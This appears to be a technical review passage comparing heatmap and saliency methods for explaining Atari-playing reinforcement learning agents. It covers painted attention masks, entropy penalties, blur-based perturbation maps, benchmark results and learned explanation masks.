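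Nobody knows a deep network's true reason for a decision, so nobody can confirm that a heatmap shows it. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) raises this problem and proposes a differentiable version of the Atari console as a test case, because its workings are fully known. A method that finds the right causes there has passed a demanding test, though a trained agent may compute its decisions very differently.

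An attention mask makes such experiments easier, because the experimenter can change the game and read the 49 weights directly. But a sideways shift can be a poor test for the scores in Yang and colleagues' agent. If everything in a cell's window moves by 8 pixels, the spacing between cells, the next cell must produce the same score, apart from effects at the edges of the frame, so even an untrained network would pass. The architecture does not guarantee the same for a mirror image, so if the high score follows a mirrored tunnel, training is a more likely cause. Filling in the tunnel without changing the rest of the frame would show whether the score depends on the tunnel.

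## Drawing the mask without pixel gradients

Few researchers have used pixel gradients to draw attention masks. *Free-Lunch Saliency* reviews nine earlier game-playing agents with built-in heatmaps. Six of them display the mask itself, raw or enlarged, and only Yang and colleagues' agent uses a gradient traced back to the pixels. *Free-Lunch Saliency* instead paints the receptive field of every cell, with brightness proportional to the cell's weight.

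### Painting receptive fields

A transposed convolution draws the mask by multiplying a kernel by each cell's weight and adding the result to the image at that cell's position. The backward pass through a convolution works the same way with the learned filter as the kernel, but here the kernel contains only ones. For the standard Atari network, the kernel is a 36×36 block that moves 8 pixels per cell, so a 7×7 mask fills exactly 84×84 pixels.

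Suppose two cells have windows on a row of six pixels. The first cell has a weight of 0.6 and its window covers pixels 1 to 4. The second has a weight of 0.3 and its window covers pixels 3 to 6.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cell | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Second cell | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Heatmap | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

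Pixels 3 and 4 are brightest only because both windows cover them. Even if an object at pixel 1 alone caused the first cell's weight, it would look dimmer than empty background at pixel 3.

On a full screen, more windows cover the pixels near the centre than those in the corners, so a perfectly even mask produces a heatmap up to 25 times as bright near the middle as in the corners. Dividing each pixel by the number of windows that cover it would remove this bias and change the row above to 0.6, 0.6, 0.45, 0.45, 0.3, 0.3.

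The method is equivalent to setting every derivative inside a cell's window to 1 and then weighting the rows of the Jacobian by the mask. It removes the speckle and, unlike stretching the mask, puts each window in its correct place. It needs no backward pass. But the picture contains no more information than the 49 weights, so it can't separate a ball from the background around it.

The painted window can also leave out pixels that the weight depends on. The parameter counts in *Free-Lunch Saliency* imply that its attention module has two 3×3 convolutions, where Yang and colleagues use 1×1. Each 3×3 layer widens a cell's receptive field by 16 pixels, so a weight can depend on 68×68 pixels, while the heatmap shows only the 36×36 pixels behind the features that the weight scales. A variant with 1×1 convolutions, for which the two areas coincide, scored about as well (621 in Breakout, compared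 with 624), so avoiding the mismatch seems to reduce the score only slightly.

### Sharper heatmaps, lower scores

Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues tested the module in two networks. The Sparse network keeps the standard convolutional layers, and its heatmaps are coarse. The Dense network has smaller receptive fields and strides, so each cell marks a smaller patch. Its finer grid produces so many features that the network fits in a graphics card's memory only with sum-pooling. Sum-pooling adds up the masked features over all locations, which loses much of the information about where things are.

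The table shows average scores for five agents per game and network, each evaluated 8,192 times.

| Game | Standard network | Sparse | Sparse with sum-pooling | Dense with sum-pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 618 | 624 | 520 | 532 |
| BeamRider | 6,949 | 6,634 | 3,356 | 866 |
| Enduro | 3,808 | 5,094 | 1,917 | 2,114 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,874 | 5,421 | 4,317 | 4,977 |
| Seaquest | 1,920 | 2,440 | 1,150 | 1,368 |
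| Space Invaders | 3,867 | 9,359 | 1,847 | 1,549 |

The Sparse network plays about as well as the standard one, which is why the paper calls its heatmaps free. Its lead in Space Invaders means little, because the standard deviation there is 13,230. The Dense network scores lower than the Sparse one in every game, but it beats a Sparse network with sum-pooling added in four of the six, so the pooling seems to cause most of the loss outside BeamRider. On a graphics card with more memory, a sharp mask without pooling might lower the scores much less.

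Small receptive fields don't guarantee a readable picture either. When the team moved the module right after the first convolutional layer, where a receptive field is only 8 pixels wide, the agents played as well as before but the images were less coherent. This may be because first-layer features describe edges and small patches, which might not be enough to tell a ball from part of a brick.

### Comparison with human gaze

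The team also compared the heatmaps with Atari-HEAD, a set of eye-tracking recordings of people playing Atari games. One of their three measures, normalised scanpath saliency, rescales each heatmap to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the points where people looked. A score of 0 is chance level. DAQN in the table is adapted from an earlier attention agent.

| Game | DAQN | Yang and colleagues' module | Sparse | Dense |
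|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.34 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 1.39 |
| Enduro | 0.59 | 0.92 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.63 | −0.14 |
| Seaquest | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Space Invaders | 1.90 | 1.78 | 1.66 | −0.23 |

Each network leads in at least one game, but none leads in all. The paper states that every model did better than random, but the Dense network's averages are below chance in Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders. The sharpest heatmaps are therefore not reliably the most human-like. Even a perfect match with human attention would not prove a heatmap correct, since an agent may rely on things that people ignore.

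These scores compare masks, and none of them comes from a gradient map, so they don't show which way of drawing a mask is best. For the gaze comparison, the paper describes only a transposed convolution followed by enlargement to the original screen size. The code that Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues released also lists a saliency file for the standard network, which has no mask, but the paper gives no gaze score for that network.

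### Penalising a diffuse mask

*Free-Lunch Saliency* ends by suggesting a penalty on the mask's entropy. The AI Safety Camp project had already tried this on Yang and colleagues' module. Entropy measures how widely the mask spreads its weight:

entropy(a) = −(a₁ log a₁ + a₂ log a₂ + … + a₄₉ log a₄₉)

Nikulin, Kosch and colleagues add λ × entropy(a) to the loss that training minimises, so a larger λ pushes the agent harder towards a concentrated mask. The table gives the entropy of four example masks, calculated with natural logarithms. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of active cells.

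| Mask | Entropy | Effective cells | Penalty at λ = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 49 cells equal | 3.89 | 49 | 0.0019 |
| Nine cells equal, the rest zero | 2.20 | 9 | 0.0011 |
| Four cells equal, the rest zero | 1.39 | 4 | 0.0007 |
| One cell at 0.9, the rest sharing 0.1 | 0.71 | 2.0 | 0.0004 |

At λ = 0.0005, the penalty did not slow training in the games the team tested. They report that in every game except BeamRider, some value of λ visibly concentrated the mask without hurting the score. None of the agents learned to play BeamRider well, so it is not really a counterexample. The team expects too strong a penalty to hurt performance by stopping an agent from relating objects that are far apart.

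Low entropy doesn't always mean that the mask covers a small area of the screen. A mask on nine evenly spread cells has little more than half the maximum entropy, but the cells' receptive fields cover practically the whole frame. Entropy also ignores the distance between cells, so a mask on four neighbouring cells has the same entropy as a mask on four cells in the corners.

The penalty also needs a mask whose weights add up to one. In a sigmoid mask, a cell with a weight of 1 adds 1 × log 1 = 0 to the entropy, so a mask with every cell fully on would receive no penalty. Dividing the weights by their sum before computing the entropy would solve this.

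Because the penalty acts during training, it can't help explain an agent that already exists. Training with it produces a different agent, which may play differently even if its score is the same.

### Tracing peaks down through the layers

A concentrated mask has few enough peaks to examine one by one. Nikulin, Kosch and colleagues find them with a simple peak-detection algorithm, then work down through the convolutional layers. At each layer they pick the strongest activations associated with the feature above, which produces a tree of features for each peak. Their interactive display shows four branches for one frame of Breakout.

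If the program kept the two strongest features at each step, it would trace one peak to two features in the third convolutional layer, four in the second and eight in the first. Each first-layer feature covers 8×8 pixels, so the eight would cover at most 512 of the 1,296 pixels in the peak's window. Unlike a heatmap, the tree of features would also show which small patterns the network combined into larger ones.

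Keeping only the strongest features can leave out weaker ones that matter more in total. If one input contributes 3 to a feature and ten others contribute 1 each, the tree shows the single input and omits the other ten. Selecting features by activation alone can also include some that contribute nothing, because the filter weight connecting them to the next layer may be zero. The team also found such displays time-consuming to build.

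The project doesn't provide a fair test of the tree against the three gradient heatmaps, because the team drew the heatmaps only for the unregularised mask and developed the tree for masks trained with the penalty. Some of the tree's clarity may therefore come from the penalty.

### Blurring patches of the frame

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, replace the derivative with an actual change to the image. They blur one small area, run the agent again and measure how much its output changes. To do this, they mix the frame I with a blurred copy of it, A:

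altered frame = (1 − M) × I + M × A

M is a soft spot centred on the chosen pixel, with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The frame is fully blurred at the centre of the spot and unchanged far away from it. The score for that position is

S = ½ × (sum of the squared changes in the action scores)

where the action scores are the policy's outputs before softmax. If two actions have scores of 2.0 and 1.0, and blurring changes them to 1.6 and 1.3, then S = ½ × (0.16 + 0.09) = 0.125. The same formula with the agent's value estimate (its forecast of future reward) gives a second heatmap.

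Greydanus and colleagues compute S at every fifth pixel in each direction and enlarge the result. Their agent's input is 80×80 pixels, so a heatmap takes 257 forward passes, one for each of the 16 × 16 = 256 altered frames and one for the unaltered frame. Computing S at every pixel would require 6,400 altered frames. SmoothGrad with 50 samples takes only 50 forward and 50 backward passes.

Blurring a completely flat area changes nothing, so the area scores exactly zero, which avoids the speckle that gradient maps often show on empty background. Greydanus and colleagues also argue that a gradient can point towards changes with no physical meaning, while a local blur at least resembles uncertainty about where an object is.

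They designed the method because they found Jacobian maps generally poor, but they compared the two only through side-by-side images, without measurements. A better test of the blur maps used agents whose correct heatmap was partly known. The researchers added pixels to the top of the screen that encoded an expert's most likely action, and trained agents to predict the expert's choices. Control agents saw random values in the same pixels. The two groups played indistinguishably, but in all three games the heatmaps clearly showed which agents relied on the hints. The researchers drew no gradient maps for this test, so gradient maps might have passed it too.

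The maps also helped people judge which agent was more robust. Of 31 students who watched a hint-reading agent and a control agent play Breakout, 35.5% judged the control agent more robust before seeing the heatmaps, and 58.1% did afterward.

A dark area is harder to interpret. In Pong, the heatmap showed almost nothing on the ball while the agent lined up a winning shot, and Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent barely needed to watch it. But blurring the ball leaves its centre in place, so the agent may still have been able to locate it. The agent also has a memory, and the method blurs only the current frame, so the ball's position in earlier frames may have been enough.

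Most Atari agents have no such memory and receive four stacked frames instead. Blurring the same spot in all four frames takes no more passes than blurring it in one, while making a separate map for each frame would take four times as many. *Reinforcement Learning with Attention that Works* (Manchin, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel, 2019) calls blurring "computationally exhaustive" for these agents, which is true only if each frame gets its own map.

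Manchin and colleagues instead adapted Grad-CAM, which backpropagates an action's score only as far as the last feature map. Stopping there avoids the noise that arises closer to the pixels. Grad-CAM averages each feature's derivatives over all locations, adds up the features weighted by these averages, and sets negative totals to zero. But the result has to be enlarged to the size of the frame, which shifts bright areas outwards, just as stretching a mask does.

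### Using perturbations to check a mask

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, used blurring to test whether an agent's masks show what it relies on. At each step, their agent computes four queries from its memory, each with its own softmax mask. In a Ms. Pac-Man example, the blur map for the policy was bright around the character and matched one of the masks. The blur map for the value estimate followed possible paths through the maze and matched another mask.

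This supports reading the masks as a guide to the agent's decisions, but Mott and colleagues judged the match by eye. Such evidence is typical of the field. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* reviewed earlier work and found that most studies inspect a single agent in a few situations.

Two of their other tests are more direct. In the first, they set every weight below 10% of a mask's maximum to zero, rescaled the rest and let the agent keep playing. Its scores in four games stayed broadly similar, so it wasn't getting much essential information from the low-weight areas. The same test would work on Yang and colleagues' module and needs no heatmap.

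In the second, they pasted an extra fish into the Seaquest image, at a time and place where none had appeared in training. The agent attended to it, moved towards it and fired. Blurring can't reveal this kind of sensitivity, because it only alters what is already on the screen. Mott and colleagues similarly note that perturbation maps miss decisions based on the absence of an object.

To find out which pixels produce a mask, one can replace the action scores in Greydanus and colleagues' formula with the 49 weights. This avoids the softmax trap, because squared changes can't cancel. It also works under saturation. In the earlier example of a saturated cell, erasing the bright object lowered the cell's weight by 0.73 although the gradient was almost zero. The other cell's weight rose by the same amount, so S would be ½ × (0.73² + 0.73²), or about 0.53.

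### How well perturbation maps perform

*Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) tested five such methods on DQN agents in four games. It included no gradient methods, so its results can't show whether perturbation works better than gradients.

Randomising the weights of the output layer changed Greydanus and colleagues' maps only a little. Huber and colleagues attribute this to the formula, which adds up the changes for all actions. Measuring only the chosen action's Q-value made the maps far more dependent on the learned weights. The equivalent for a mask would be to measure one cell instead of all 49, though the map would then explain only that cell.

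They also ran an insertion test, which starts with a completely covered frame and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, starting with the brightest on the heatmap. If the heatmap is right, the chosen action's Q-value should recover quickly. The table shows the average score in Frostbite (higher is better) for two ways of covering the frame.

| Heatmap made with | Frame covered in black | Frame covered in random values |
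|---|---|---|
| Black patches | 5.65 | 0.56 |
| Grey patches | 0.50 | 3.54 |
| Greydanus and colleagues' blur | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Random ranking of the pixels | 0.51 | 0.88 |

Black patches do very well when the test also uses black, and worse than a random ranking when it doesn't. Changing the patches to grey reverses the result. A perturbation map therefore shows how the agent responds to one kind of change. Someone who wants to know what would happen if an object disappeared should use the background colour. The blur maps were close to random here, but did better in Breakout and Space Invaders.

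The results also depended on what was being explained. SARFA, a method that isolates the effect on the chosen action, was best at explaining the choice between actions, while plain patches were better at explaining the agent's estimate of how good its situation was. In the Ms. Pac-Man maps that Huber and colleagues inspected, SARFA never highlighted the score display, which helps to predict future reward but isn't needed to choose a direction. All the other methods often highlighted it.

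Speed depends mostly on the size of the altered area. On the graphics card used, a blur with a radius of 3 pixels took 2.6 seconds per heatmap, or about 44 minutes for 1,000 game steps. A radius of 1 pixel took 23 seconds per heatmap.

### Learned explanation masks

A separate network can learn to draw the heatmap. VisionMask, from Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, looks at a frame and outputs one mask per action, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The program keeps the pixels with high values, replaces the others with background and shows the result to the agent, whose own weights stay fixed. Training rewards masks that

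- lead the agent to its original action, and away from it when the mask belongs to a different action
- leave the agent undecided when it sees only the pixels outside the mask
- cover a small share of the frame.

Training still backpropagates through the agent, but it uses the gradients to adjust the explaining network and never displays them. Once trained, VisionMask needs no access to the agent's internals. The main drawback is that every agent needs its own explaining network.

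In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent chose its original action on 98.7% of the frames masked by VisionMask, compared with 46.1% for Greydanus and colleagues' maps and 42.4% for SARFA. This comparison favours VisionMask, because it was trained for exactly this task and the other two were not designed to filter images. In a deletion test, its lead over SARFA was much smaller (17.0 against 18.8, lower is better). None of the five methods compared used pixel gradients. In a survey of 63 people, over 89% found the masks helpful, but the respondents saw no other kind of heatmap.

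The rule for the mask's size also seems to conflict with its stated purpose. Zuo and colleagues want to allow an empty mask when nothing on the screen supports an action, but their formula penalises masks smaller than the maximum area as well as larger ones. With the maximum set at 10% of the frame, an empty mask gets the same penalty as one that covers 20%, so the penalty encourages VisionMask to highlight something even when nothing is relevant.

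Other recent designs build the explanation into the agent. *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (Pham and Cangelosi, 2025) addresses the displacement between a mask and the objects on the screen by splitting the feature extractor into two modules. The first produces a spatially accurate mask for people to read, and the second converts the features into a form from which the agent can learn efficiently. Like the Dense network, this design aims for a sharp mask, but it adds a stage intended to protect learning.

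In *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026), the agent makes its own heatmap by choosing from masks that each reveal one cell of a simple grid world. It selects cells that help an observer infer its policy and leaves out cells that would suggest a different policy. In preliminary tests, it mostly revealed rewards and obstacles. A heatmap chosen this way may be easy to understand, but a cell left dark could still have influenced the agent's action.
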